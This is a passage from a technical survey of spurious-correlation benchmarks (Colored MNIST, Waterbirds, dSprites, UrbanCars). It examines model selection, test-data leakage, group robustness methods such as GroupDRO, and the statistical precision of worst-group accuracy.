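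The same paper proposes a way to time the penalty using training environments only. The method uses a validation set with the training colour strengths and tracks the gap between training and validation accuracy. When the gap starts to widen, the network has begun to memorise, and the penalty weight should go up. On Colored MNIST this moment coincided with the best test accuracy. But the researchers formed the rule by watching runs on Colored MNIST, and they say it needs testing on another task. The rule also doesn't specify how large the penalty should be.

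*Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2022) changes the validation data instead. The method first trains a network to predict which environment an image came from, given the image's label and features extracted from the image. Since the environments differ only in how colour relates to the label, the extracted features have to represent colour. The method then pairs each validation image with the image whose features are most similar among those with a different label. For example, it pairs a red image labelled 1 with a red image labelled 0. In the resulting set, colour should no longer predict the label, so a model that uses colour scores about 50%, a model that uses shape scores 75%, and ordinary validation ranks them correctly.

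This relies on a weak signal. With colour strengths of 0.8 and 0.9, even the best possible guess about an image's environment is right only 55% of the time. The method would have nothing to learn from if both environments had the same colour strength.

The table shows accuracy on the reversed environment as Li and colleagues changed the validation data and then the training data as well. CORAL matches the means and covariances of features across environments.

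| Method | Ordinary validation | Balanced validation | Balanced validation and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 10.0 | 30.7 | 69.7 |
| IRM | 10.2 | 40.1 | 67.6 |
| REx | 10.2 | 49.9 | 68.3 |
| CORAL | 9.9 | 33.2 | 68.0 |

Balanced validation raised IRM's average over the three environments from 52.0% to 61.4%, but every method stayed at or below chance on the reversed environment. There, ERM scored about the same as with DomainBed's oracle, so better selection could hardly have improved it further. IRM recovered only a little over half of the gain from oracle selection. The pairing reduces the link between colour and label without fully removing it, which may explain part of the shortfall. Balancing the training data produced the large improvement, and plain ERM then did as well as the specialised methods.

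Another option is to give the benchmark a separate validation environment. In Camelyon17, the model has to detect tumours in tissue images from five hospitals. In the *WILDS* version, three hospitals supply the training data, one the validation data and one the test data. Zhang and colleagues compared tuning on the validation hospital with tuning on held-back images from the training hospitals. ERM scored 70.2% with the validation hospital and 66.6% with the held-back images, but the standard deviation over five seeds was about nine points in both cases. IRM scored 68.5% and 68.6% respectively. The choice of validation data may matter here, but the scores vary too much across seeds to tell.

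In a coloured-digit benchmark, the builder would have to choose the cue strength in the validation environment, and that choice can determine the result. With the usual 25% label noise, a perfect shape model scores higher on validation if the cue strength is below 0.75, and a colour model scores higher if it is above. A validation environment with random colours is a reasonable compromise, as long as the paper says that it gives the method indirect information about which feature is unreliable.

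### Limiting leaks that remain

DomainBed's rules do not stop test data from influencing the search ranges. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out that a researcher can use test data to find good settings, set a narrow range around them, and then run the official random search within that range, and the published procedure would look correct. They propose testing each trained model on several environments at once, because one group of settings is less likely to suit several test distributions by chance.

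To measure the effect, they took two image datasets with six environments each, trained on three and tested on the other three. They defined leakage as the accuracy gained by choosing settings with test data instead of held-back training data. In one half of NICO++, a dataset of objects in different surroundings, leakage fell from 1.26 points with one test environment to 0.72 with three. In the other half, it fell from 0.49 to 0.10. For DomainNet, which contains photographs, sketches and other styles of image, the reductions were 35% and 38%.

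All of these leaks are small compared with the 55 points that IRM gained from the oracle on reversed colours. More test environments might not help much there. If the test sets had colour strengths of 0.1 and 0.9, a colour model would average 50% and a shape model 75%, so selecting by test accuracy would still favour models that avoid colour, but it would no longer favour models that had learned the reversed relationship between colour and label.

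Yu and colleagues also treat pretrained weights as a possible source of test-data leakage. Most photograph benchmarks start from a network trained on labelled ImageNet pictures, some of which resemble the test images. On the Office-Home dataset, training only the last layer of such a network gave a test score of 67.9%, compared with 65.5% for training all of it, so much of the score evidently came from the pretraining. They recommend starting from random weights or from a network pretrained without labels. Pretraining without labels changed the ranking of methods. Fishr fell from third to eighth of ten, and RSC, which hides the most influential features during training, rose from seventh to second. DomainBed's Colored MNIST networks avoid this problem because they are not pretrained.

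Their protocol also trains fewer networks. It draws ten hyperparameter settings for each method and test condition, then trains the best one twice more with new seeds, for a total of 12 networks instead of 60. Because all three final runs share one search, the spread between them shows the effect of random seeds but not the effect of which settings were drawn, which DomainBed's full repetitions were designed to capture.

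### Reporting seeds, budgets and errors

Besides the number of settings, a paper's account of its tuning budget should give the range for each setting, explain how the researchers chose that range, and count every time test accuracy influenced a choice, including the choice of checkpoint. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with ERM pretraining, the grid for IRM had five penalty weights, five pretraining lengths and 25 stopping points, giving 625 combinations to compare by test accuracy, against 20 in DomainBed.

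Baselines need as many tuning runs as the new method. Suppose all settings are equally good and random variation between runs has a standard deviation of two points. Under oracle selection, the best of 20 runs will be about 3.7 points above the average run, and the best of five about 2.3. A method with 20 runs would beat an identical baseline with five by about 1.4 points.

Changing a range partway through is legitimate if the reason does not involve test data. Yu and colleagues lowered the range of MMD's penalty weight after seeing that the training loss did not fall, and they report both ranges.

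The symbol ± needs an explanation every time. In DomainBed's tables it gives the standard error over three repetitions, and in Zhang and colleagues' Colored MNIST tables it gives the standard deviation over ten runs. The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, so Zhang and colleagues' 68.9 ± 1.1 for IRM would be 68.9 ± 0.3 with standard errors. With only three repetitions, a 95% confidence interval extends about 4.3 standard errors each way, rather than the usual two. DomainBed's oracle score of 65.2 ± 0.8 for IRM therefore has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 62 to 69.

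A standard error can be correct and still not show how the individual repetitions scored. Under leave-one-domain-out selection, MMD scored 22.8 ± 10.5 on reversed colours, the best result of the nine methods. Two repetitions near 10% and one near 48% would produce about those figures, in which case MMD never beat chance and followed colour completely in two of the three repetitions. With only three repetitions, a paper can print all the scores for each environment.

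## Waterbirds: pasted backgrounds and error in the worst group

DomainBed's averages hid the one environment in which ERM failed. Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with replaced backgrounds, avoids this problem because its main score is accuracy in the worst group. It has become a standard test for methods meant to ignore spurious cues. But its score is calculated from a few hundred images, and papers that report it often differ in tuning, pretraining and use of group labels.

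### How the images are made

Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds from two existing photograph collections. CUB covers 200 bird species and includes an outline of each bird, and Places contains scenes.

1. Label each bird by its species. Seabirds (such as albatrosses, gulls and terns) and waterfowl (such as mallards and grebes) count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds.
2. Cut the bird out along its outline and paste it onto a water scene (ocean or natural lake) or a land scene (bamboo or broadleaf forest).
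3. In the training set, give 95% of the birds in each class the matching background.

| Group | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |

In the validation and test sets, half of the birds in each class have a land background and half a water background. The background therefore doesn't predict the class at test time, whereas in Colored MNIST the correlation between colour and label is reversed. A model that used only the background would classify 50% of the test images correctly and 0% of those in the worst group.

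Waterbirds on land are hard to classify because their background points to the wrong class and because waterbirds are the rarer class. Worst-group accuracy combines the two effects.

Two later papers assign these counts to the wrong birds. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, and Kirichenko and colleagues both give 56 as the number of landbirds on water. *Just Train Twice* (2021) describes the minority groups without this error. The swap does not necessarily affect any scores, but anyone who rebuilt the dataset from those descriptions would make waterbirds the more common class.

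### GroupDRO

ERM can lower its average loss by neglecting 56 images in favour of the other 4,739. GroupDRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, minimises the loss of the worst group instead:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i).$$

An earlier algorithm picked the single worst group at each step, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable in some settings. Their version keeps a weight $q_g$ for every group and repeats three steps:

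1. Draw a group at random, then an example from it.
2. Multiply the group's weight by $\exp(\eta_q \ell)$, where $\ell$ is the example's loss and $\eta_q$ a step size, and rescale all the weights to sum to 1.
3. Update the network on that example, with the step scaled by $q_g$.

Groups with high losses gain weight gradually. With a step size of 0.01, after 100 updates of each group, one whose loss stayed at 2.0 would have about 6.7 times the weight of one whose loss stayed at 0.1.

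GroupDRO needs a group label for every training image, but the labels don't have to be perfect. On CelebA, the researchers replaced gender with a related attribute, wearing lipstick, and added four irrelevant attributes, which made 64 groups. GroupDRO then reached 78.9% accuracy in the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7% when it used gender and 37.8% for ERM.

### Regularisation changes the result

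The table shows results on Waterbirds for a ResNet-50, a standard image network, pretrained on ImageNet. The strong penalty on large weights was 10,000 times as strong as the usual one.

| Training | Method | Worst group, training | Worst group, test | Average, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 300 epochs | ERM | 100.0 | 60.0 | 97.3 |
| | GroupDRO | 100.0 | 76.9 | 97.4 |
| Strong penalty | ERM | 35.7 | 21.3 | 95.7 |
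| | GroupDRO | 97.5 | 84.6 | 96.6 |
| One epoch | ERM | 7.1 | 6.7 | 93.8 |
| | GroupDRO | 74.2 | 86.0 | 93.2 |

Once a network fits every training image, all its group losses are close to zero, so GroupDRO has little left to minimise. A strong penalty or a short training run prevents a perfect fit, and training then trades accuracy in one group against accuracy in another. ERM fits the rare group poorly under these conditions. It correctly classifies 20 of the 56 training images of waterbirds on land (35.7%) with the strong penalty, and four (7.1%) with the short run.

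Sagawa and colleagues conclude that GroupDRO does no better than ERM without strong regularisation. This holds for CelebA, where both reached 41.1% worst-group accuracy, but on Waterbirds GroupDRO was 17 points ahead with standard regularisation.

Even with the strong penalty, GroupDRO's accuracy was 15.4 points lower in test than in training for waterbirds on land, and 1.0 point lower for the largest group. To allow for this, the researchers added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss. At $C = 2$, the best value on validation data, this adds 0.27 for the smallest group and 0.03 for the largest, so training concentrates on the small groups before their loss is high. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, and average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

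In a wider search over settings, worst-group accuracy was 63.7% with ERM and 91.4% with GroupDRO. Simple reweighting, which draws all four groups equally often, gave 88.0%, so GroupDRO's adaptive weights added 3.4 points on Waterbirds. They added 12.9 points on MultiNLI, a text dataset, where GroupDRO scored 77.7% and reweighting scored 64.8%, below ERM's 66.4%.

### When larger models do worse on rare groups

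If stopping a network from fitting every example helps, a smaller network might help too. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, varied model size while reweighting the groups to count equally. For CelebA they widened a small image network. For Waterbirds they passed each image through a fixed pretrained network, computed up to 10,000 random combinations of its features, and trained a logistic regression on these. They used the same random combinations on simulated data.

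| Data | Worst-group error, best small model | Worst-group error, models with zero training error |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% | over 60% for the largest |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |
| Simulated | 28.5% | about 55% |

Average error improved with size on all three. Without reweighting, worst-group error was high at every size, so the larger models lost the benefit of reweighting.

The simulation shows when this happens. Each of its 3,000 training examples has 100 core numbers and 100 spurious ones:

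$$x_{\text{core}} \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mathbf{1},\, 100 I), \qquad x_{\text{spu}} \sim \mathcal{N}(a\mathbf{1},\, I).$$

The label $y$ and the cue $a$ are both $+1$ or $-1$, and they agree in 90% of the examples. The core numbers are so noisy that the best possible rule based on them is wrong 15.9% of the time, while the spurious numbers reveal $a$ almost perfectly. Larger models had higher worst-group error only when the majority groups were large enough and the spurious numbers were informative enough relative to the core ones. When the cue and label agreed in half of the examples, the large models beat all the small ones. Replacing the spurious numbers with pure noise also stopped larger models from having higher worst-group error.

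The proposed explanation for this depends on how many examples a model has to memorise. A model that follows the cue must memorise the 300 examples in which cue and label disagree, while one that follows the core numbers must memorise the 480 or so that the best core rule gets wrong. If training favours the solution with less to memorise, a large model will follow the cue. A small model cannot memorise either set, and reweighting gives errors on the rare groups more weight in the loss, so it has to use the core numbers.

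They proved a version of this for linear models with many extra noise features. The squared size of a model's weights grows with the number of minority examples if the model uses the cue, and with the total number of examples if it uses the core feature. Of the models that fit the data, the one with the smallest weights therefore uses the cue. The theorem requires at least 2,000 of every 2,001 examples to be in the majority, far more than the 95% in Waterbirds, so the experiments are better evidence about that dataset.

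### Why subsampling and reweighting differ

Reweighting multiplies the loss on rare examples, while subsampling discards common examples until all groups are equally large. Both balance the groups, but they can lead a large model to different solutions.

A large logistic regression without regularisation converges to the boundary that separates the classes with the widest margin. That boundary depends on which points are in the training set, not on their weights, so any positive weights eventually give the same classifier. Subsampling removes points, which can move the boundary. It also changes how many examples the model must memorise. In the simulation, subsampling would leave 600 examples, of which the cue misclassifies 300 and the best core rule about 95, so a model that used the core numbers would have fewer examples to memorise.

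On CelebA, a large model trained on 3.4% of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best reweighted model. Its average error was also slightly lower. For Waterbirds, subsampling leaves 224 images, 56 per group.

*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that balancing helps widest-margin classifiers when the data have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are fairly common. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) analyses ERM without reweighting and proves a trade-off between reliance on the cue and test loss on the training distribution, so using the cue can lower that loss.

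### How precise a worst-group score is

A group accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ test images has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. The standard errors that Sagawa and colleagues published imply about 640 test images in the worst group. For ERM's 63.7%,

$$\sqrt{0.637 \times 0.363 / 640} = 0.019,$$

or 1.9 points. For GroupDRO's 91.4% it is 1.1 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 89 to 94. If the test set had kept the training cue strength, only about 64 waterbirds would have had a land background, and the standard errors would have been 6.0 and 3.5 points. The researchers rebalanced the test set for this reason. They could not generate more blond men for CelebA, where the worst group has only about 180 test images.

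Two models tested on the same images share some of this error. If exactly one of them is right on $d$ of the $n$ images, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is about $\sqrt{d}/n$. With $d = 40$ and $n = 640$, that is 1.0 point, so a lead of less than two points could easily be due to chance.

The ± figure in most tables is the spread between training runs. Every run uses the same test images, so this spread does not show how much the score would change with a new sample of birds.

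Taking a minimum also biases the score downwards. Suppose that $k$ groups all have a true accuracy $p$ and $n$ test images each. Chance makes some of them look worse than others, and the lowest measured accuracy is on average about

$$p - c_k\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}, \qquad c_2 = 0.56,\quad c_4 = 1.03,\quad c_{16} = 1.77 .$$

For $p = 0.9$ and $n = 640$, the bias is 0.7 points with two groups and 2.1 with sixteen. It almost vanishes if one group is far worse than the rest, because that group then has the lowest accuracy in every sample. The measure therefore understates worst-group accuracy slightly more for a method that equalises the groups than for ERM.

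The bias also complicates comparisons between datasets. Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023) trained over 5,000 models for *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* and found that the gap between worst-group and average accuracy is harder to close when a dataset has more groups. One of their new datasets has sixteen. The bias would produce part of such a gap even if every group were equally easy.

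With several training runs, the score also depends on the order of calculation. If the worst group changes between runs, averaging the worst group's accuracy from each run gives a lower score than averaging each group's accuracy across runs and then taking the lowest. Otherwise the two scores are equal.

### Which average?

Waterbirds papers usually report average accuracy beside the worst-group figure, but the groups appear in different proportions in the test and training sets. Sagawa and colleagues therefore estimate in-distribution accuracy by weighting each group's test accuracy by its share of the training data.

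A hypothetical model scores 99.5% on landbirds on land, 80% on landbirds on water, 60% on waterbirds on land and 96% on waterbirds on water. Its reweighted average is 97.5%, but its average is about 87% if all test images count equally and 83.9% if the four groups count equally.

As in the cow-camel example, errors in the small groups barely lower the reweighted average. A rule that used only the background would score 95%, close to the 95.7% that ERM scores with a strong penalty.

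### Group labels in the validation set

Many methods avoid group labels in training because labelling every image is expensive. *Just Train Twice* trains an ordinary model briefly, then trains a second one with extra copies of the examples the first got wrong. But it still uses group labels on the validation set to choose its settings.

Idrissi and colleagues compared seven methods on Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets, first choosing settings and stopping points by worst-group validation accuracy, which requires group labels, and then by average validation accuracy. The switch to average accuracy lowered worst-group test accuracy, averaged over the datasets, by 15.6 points for ERM, 14.9 for GroupDRO and 19.7 for Just Train Twice. When group labels were used in validation, GroupDRO, which also uses them in training, beat ERM by only 7.0 points on average, so the labels mattered more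 for selection than for training.

Joshi and colleagues found that a poor choice of hyperparameters, even within carefully chosen ranges, could lower performance by over 70 points. As in DomainBed, results depend on the selection rule, but this is easy to overlook in Waterbirds because the background does not predict the bird type in the supplied validation set. Sagawa and colleagues say they balanced that set to compare methods under stable settings, and that a real validation set would probably share the training skew.

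The balanced set is also small, with about 1,200 images (20% of CUB's training images), of which roughly 140 show waterbirds on land. At 90% accuracy, the standard error for that group is about 2.5 points, so the setting that scores best in a search may do so partly by chance.

### Balancing as a neglected baseline

Idrissi and colleagues gave each method 50 random combinations of settings and ran each combination five times. The table compares their worst-group results on Waterbirds with those from the wider search by Sagawa and colleagues. Both studies used a pretrained ResNet-50.

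| Method | Group labels in training | Sagawa and colleagues | Idrissi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 63.7 | 85.5 |
| Just Train Twice | No | – | 85.6 |
| Reweighting classes | No | – | 86.1 |
| Reweighting groups | Yes | 88.0 | 87.6 |
| Subsampling groups | Yes | – | 89.1 |
| GroupDRO | Yes | 91.4 | 87.1 |

GroupDRO's lead over ERM shrank from 27.7 points in the 2019 study to 1.6 in the 2021 study, mostly because ERM improved. Both studies chose the stopping point by worst-group validation accuracy, so this criterion alone cannot explain the change. The 2021 search also covered batch size, and its best ERM setting used batches of four images, versus 128 in 2019. The comparison does not isolate the cause, but it shows that tuning can greatly change a baseline's accuracy.

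Subsampling did best on Waterbirds, although its lead over GroupDRO was within the spread between runs. It was about seven times faster per epoch than GroupDRO. Without early stopping and strong penalties, subsampling lost 1.5 points on average, while GroupDRO lost 10.3. This difference fits the theory, since reweighting needs regularisation to have an effect and subsampling does not.

Balancing was not enough on MultiNLI, where GroupDRO scored 78.0% and the next best method 69.6%. The cue there, a negation word, appears in a small share of the examples, and Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing discards too much data to remove a mild correlation. They also ask whether a benchmark that a model can solve with so few images is too easy.

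### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues tested whether networks trained on Waterbirds fail to learn about birds, or learn about them but still rely on the background. They rebuilt the dataset with three cue strengths and made another version with every bird on a plain grey background. The table shows the worst-group accuracy of ERM.

| Training images | Usual test images | Birds on grey |
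|---|---|---|
| Cue strength 0.5 | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| Cue strength 0.95 | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| Cue strength 1.0 | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Birds on grey | 75.2 | 95.5 |

On grey backgrounds the networks recognise birds about equally well whatever the cue strength in training, so they must have learned the relevant features. The network in the last row never saw a background in training, so it cannot have learned the cue. It still scores only 75.2% on the usual test images, probably because real backgrounds are new to it. The network trained at a cue strength of 0.5 is therefore a better reference for what is achievable on those images.

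Deep feature reweighting refits the last layer, as in the experiments with coloured digits. On Waterbirds, it raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% and lowered average accuracy from 98.1% to 94.2%.

The new layer is trained on the validation set, which GroupDRO uses only to choose settings. That set has roughly 140 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set, so the method is trained on more examples of the rare group than competing methods are. Kirichenko and colleagues clearly mark this use of the data in their results and argue that anyone with group-labelled data should train on it. That is sensible advice for practitioners, but a fair comparison would train every method on the same images.

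Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, used the procedure to find out what GroupDRO improves. Before the last layer was retrained, ERM scored 68.8% on the worst group and GroupDRO scored 90.6%. Afterwards, ERM scored 91.1% and GroupDRO 90.0%. GroupDRO's features were therefore no better than ERM's, and its advantage came from how its last layer weighted them. Strong penalties likewise improved ERM's worst-group score before retraining but did not consistently produce better features.

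### What the pretrained network contributes

Nearly all Waterbirds results come from networks pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many images of birds. Izmailov and colleagues measured how much this pretraining contributes by training only the last layer of networks whose other layers had never been trained on Waterbirds. ConvNext is a newer image network than ResNet-50, and ImageNet-22k is a larger version of ImageNet with many more classes.

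| Network and pretraining | Without training on Waterbirds | After training on Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-1k | 88.2 | 92.9 |
| ConvNext Large, ImageNet-22k | 94.0 | 94.3 |
| ConvNext Large, ImageNet-22k then 1k | – | 97.2 |

A pretrained ResNet-50 with frozen weights and a new last layer nearly matches GroupDRO on Waterbirds, and a frozen ConvNext beats GroupDRO. Many of the bird types in Waterbirds are classes in ImageNet-22k, so the ConvNext's pretraining had in effect already covered part of the task. A ResNet-50 trained from random weights was not competitive.

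When a paper introduces a new method together with a new backbone, readers therefore cannot attribute the gain to the method. Izmailov and colleagues advise against using Waterbirds as a primary measure of feature learning, especially with large-scale pretraining. Their results also limit what we can conclude from the model-size study, because one of the larger networks they tried scored best once its last layer was trained on balanced data.

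### Mislabelled birds

Some land birds in the dataset are labelled as waterbirds. *MaskTune* (2022) attributes these errors to similar species names, releases a corrected dataset, and reruns ERM and GroupDRO on it. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) still lists the Eastern Towhee, a kind of sparrow, as a water species, probably because an automatic search for "tern" also matched the end of "Eastern".

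CUB has about 30 test images per species, so about 15 of the 640 images in the worst group (2.3%) would show towhees on land. A model that correctly classified them as landbirds would lose 2.3 points of worst-group accuracy, while one that had learned the wrong label from the training images would lose nothing. Papers should state which version of the labels they used, because an error of this size is larger than the differences between the leading methods.

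### Scores in 2026

Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026) introduced GRSSL in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*. The method cuts out each training bird with pretrained segmentation models and uses an image generator to paint four new backgrounds around it. The network learns to produce similar features for the same bird on different backgrounds and then trains with GroupDRO. All methods in the table used a ResNet-50, and the ± figures are standard deviations over three runs.

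| Method | Group labels, training / validation | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| GRSSL | Yes / yes | 92.5 ± 0.3 |
| DaC, which recombines parts of training images | No / yes | 92.4 ± 0.4 |
| Deep feature reweighting | No / yes | 92.3 ± 0.4 |
| GroupDRO | Yes / yes | 91.6 ± 1.3 |
| ERM | No / no | 70.8 ± 0.5 |

The top three scores are tied, because a lead of 0.1 points is less than one bird in 640 and sampling of the test set alone gives each score a standard error of about one point.

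The 21.7-point improvement over ERM holds for these runs, but ERM was the only method in the table that didn't use group labels in validation. With those labels and a thorough hyperparameter search, Idrissi and colleagues got 85.5% from ERM, which would reduce DaC's lead to about seven points. The group-label column also has the same entry for deep feature reweighting and DaC, so it doesn't show that deep feature reweighting trains on the validation images.

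Newer methods use other kinds of outside information that such a column does not record. GRSSL depends on large pretrained segmentation and image-generation models. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) uses 287 hand-labelled masks to learn to separate birds from backgrounds. It also tests a general vision-language model by giving it a picture and an instruction to ignore the background.

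There is little left to gain with a ResNet-50. GroupDRO scored 91.4% in 2019, and Kirichenko and colleagues reached 91.9% with ordinary training on data without the background cue. At 92.5%, most of the remaining errors are therefore probably failures to recognise the bird or wrong labels, which a method that only reduces reliance on the background cannot fix.

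## Rendered and generated images with several adjustable cues

Waterbirds has one cue at one strength, and changing the strength means pasting the images together again. Rendering software avoids this because it draws each image from settings that the builder can vary separately. dSprites, a common example, contains 737,280 small images, each showing one shape on a black background. They cover every combination of three shapes (ellipse, heart and square), six sizes, 40 orientations and 1,024 positions, and researchers often add colour as a further factor. Shapes3D likewise covers every combination of its settings, but shows solid objects in a coloured room.

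### Changing only the mix of combinations

Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, describe each image $x$ by attributes $y^1, \dots, y^K$, one of which is the label, and write

$$p(y^{1:K}, x) = p(y^{1:K})\,p(x \mid y^{1:K}).$$

They keep $p(x \mid y^{1:K})$ fixed, so a red heart looks the same in training and at test, and change only how often each combination occurs. In the test set, all combinations are equally common. The training set departs from this in one of three ways:

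- **Spurious correlation:** It contains all the images in which the cue agrees with the label, plus $N$ images drawn from the balanced distribution.
- **Low-data drift:** Some values of an attribute are rare, as when only a handful of shapes of any kind are red.
- **Unseen data shift:** Some values are missing altogether. At least two others must be present, so that a model can learn that the attribute varies.

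For a spurious correlation, $N$ sets the cue strength. Suppose each of three shapes has its own colour, and the training set has 10,000 correlated images and 100 balanced ones. The colour and shape then mismatch in about 67 images, or about 11 for each of the six mismatched combinations, so the cue strength is 99.3%. A model that used only colour would score 33% at test. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) builds on the same three shifts, but its example of a spurious correlation has only red squares, yellow ellipses and blue hearts, so the cue strength is 100%.

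The 2021 study also varied label noise and the total number of training images. It tested 19 methods on four synthetic and two real datasets, training more than 85,000 networks. No method was best throughout. CycleGAN, a network that learns to convert images from one attribute value to another, such as red hearts into blue ones, was the most consistent under spurious correlation. Pretraining on ImageNet did best under low-data drift and was among the best for unseen values. With less training data, hand-designed augmentation did poorly, while pretraining and CycleGAN still helped.

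These methods require different prior information. Using CycleGAN requires knowing which attribute varies, and random colour changes help only if someone already suspects colour. Wiles and colleagues found such changes essential on Shapes3D but harmful on Camelyon17, which contains images of stained tissue. In nearly all settings, they also selected models using validation data from the training distribution. This can favour a model that relies on the cue, as it did in DomainBed.

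Results also depended on which attribute was the label. On dSprites, every method generalised perfectly to shapes missing from training when the label was colour, but the methods did not generalise perfectly to missing colours when the label was shape.

The strength of the correlation can change the result of a comparison too. *How Robust is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?* (2022) used CdSprites, a version of dSprites with an adjustable correlation between colour and shape. When the correlation was perfect, networks pretrained without labels (self-supervised learning) did clearly better on shifted data than supervised ones. At any lower correlation, the two were about equal, so an experiment that tested only the perfect correlation would have suggested that self-supervised learning had a general advantage.

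### Which cue networks choose when all are equally good

In the benchmarks so far, a network may follow the spurious cue because it predicts the training labels better or because it is easier to learn. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, removed the difference in predictiveness by making every cue predict the training labels perfectly. Each cue has $L$ values, one per class, and in training all the cues change together. With three classes, for example, every training image might show a small red square, a medium green ellipse or a large blue heart, so colour, size or shape alone would identify the class.

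The researchers then tested the network on all combinations and scored the same predictions once for each cue:

$$A_k = \frac{1}{L^K}\sum_{c} \Pr[f(X_c) = c_k].$$

Here $c = (c_1, \dots, c_K)$ is one combination of values for the $K$ cues, and $X_c$ is an image with those values. A network that uses only colour scores 100% when colour determines the correct answer and $1/L$ when any other cue does.

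One study used colour, size, shape and orientation as cues on dSprites, with three values each, and trained three kinds of network ten times each. Colour accuracy was near 100% for all three. For a simple feedforward network and a vision transformer, accuracy on the other cues was 33.3%, the score expected when a network ignores a cue. A small ResNet also used size, shape and orientation to some extent, in that order. When colour was no longer a predictive cue, size took its place.

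To explain this order of preference, the researchers propose that networks prefer cues that a simpler function can compute. They estimated each cue's complexity by finding the narrowest ResNet that could learn it with less than 1% training error. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600, while 273,000 were not enough for orientation. This matches the order of preference, but it is a correlation over four cues, and it uses the parameter count of one family of networks as a proxy for complexity. The researchers also measured how far they could perturb a trained network before retraining moved it to a different cue, and this measurement put shape ahead of size.

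This test helps a builder judge how hard a benchmark will be. Colour against shape is close to the worst case for a network, while a dataset with orientation as the spurious cue might produce few failures even at high cue strength. The test does not measure robustness, because no cue is the correct one.

In the same design on UTKFace, a collection of face photographs, the cues ranked in the order ethnicity, gender, age. None of the three accounted for the networks' perfect accuracy on images that matched the training pattern, which suggests that the photographs contained another, unlabelled cue. Rendered images rule this out because their builder knows every factor.

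### Two cues in one photograph

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced UrbanCars to test what happens when a method removes one of two shortcuts. The task is to classify a car as urban (such as a sedan or hatchback) or country (such as a truck or van). Each image shows a car pasted onto an urban or country background, with a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, on its right. Background and object each agree with the label in 95% of the training images, independently of each other. Both therefore agree in 90.25% of the images, only one in 9.5%, and neither in 0.25%.

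Worst-group accuracy across the eight groups mostly reflects the two in which both cues are misleading. The paper therefore reports how far accuracy falls below in-distribution accuracy when only the background is unusual, only the object, or both. The table shows these changes in percentage points when group labels are available during training for both cues, one cue or neither.

| Method | Cue labels in training | In-distribution | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
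|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 97.6 | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| GroupDRO | Both | 91.6 | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| GroupDRO | Background | 96.0 | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| GroupDRO | Object | 95.7 | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Subsampling | Both | 71.1 | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |
| Subsampling | Background | 92.6 | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Subsampling | Object | 93.1 | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |

ERM's accuracy drops far more when both cues are misleading than the sum of its drops when only one is, because in those groups the other cue still predicts the correct label. A benchmark with a single cue cannot show this effect.

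Balancing one cue increased reliance on the other, which became the best shortcut left. For example, after subsampling balances the backgrounds within each class, the background no longer predicts the label, but the object still matches the label 95% of the time. Balancing one cue still improved accuracy on the hardest images, those with both cues unusual, compared with no correction in all four of these rows. Subsampling on both cues removed nearly all the reliance but left only about ten images per group, which probably explains its low in-distribution accuracy.

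Methods that infer the groups had a related problem. Just Train Twice relies on the mistakes of its first network, so it corrects for whichever cue that network learned first. After one epoch on UrbanCars, ERM's predictions matched the background 82.6% of the time and the object 60.6%. After two epochs, both figures were about 71%. With a first stage of one epoch, Just Train Twice reduced the accuracy drop from unusual backgrounds to 8.1 points but increased the drop from unusual objects to 13.3. With two epochs, the drops were 23.3 points for backgrounds and 5.3 for objects.

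Li and colleagues did better by training a separate last layer for each known cue, using images in which they had altered that cue. Another layer weights the predictions of these layers. With this method, the three losses fell to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points. The method needs no cue labels, but its users have to know what the cues are and how to edit them.

Tuning accounts for part of the difficulty of UrbanCars. Joshi and colleagues tried 16 random hyperparameter settings per method and reran the best three. Worst-group scores were 23% higher on average than in the original paper. ERM reached 56.8%, while the original ERM network averaged 28.4% over the two hardest groups. The test set has 1,000 images, or 125 per group, so a score near 80% has a standard error of about 3.6 points. Their top methods, at 84.3%, 82.7% and 81.9%, are therefore too close to rank.

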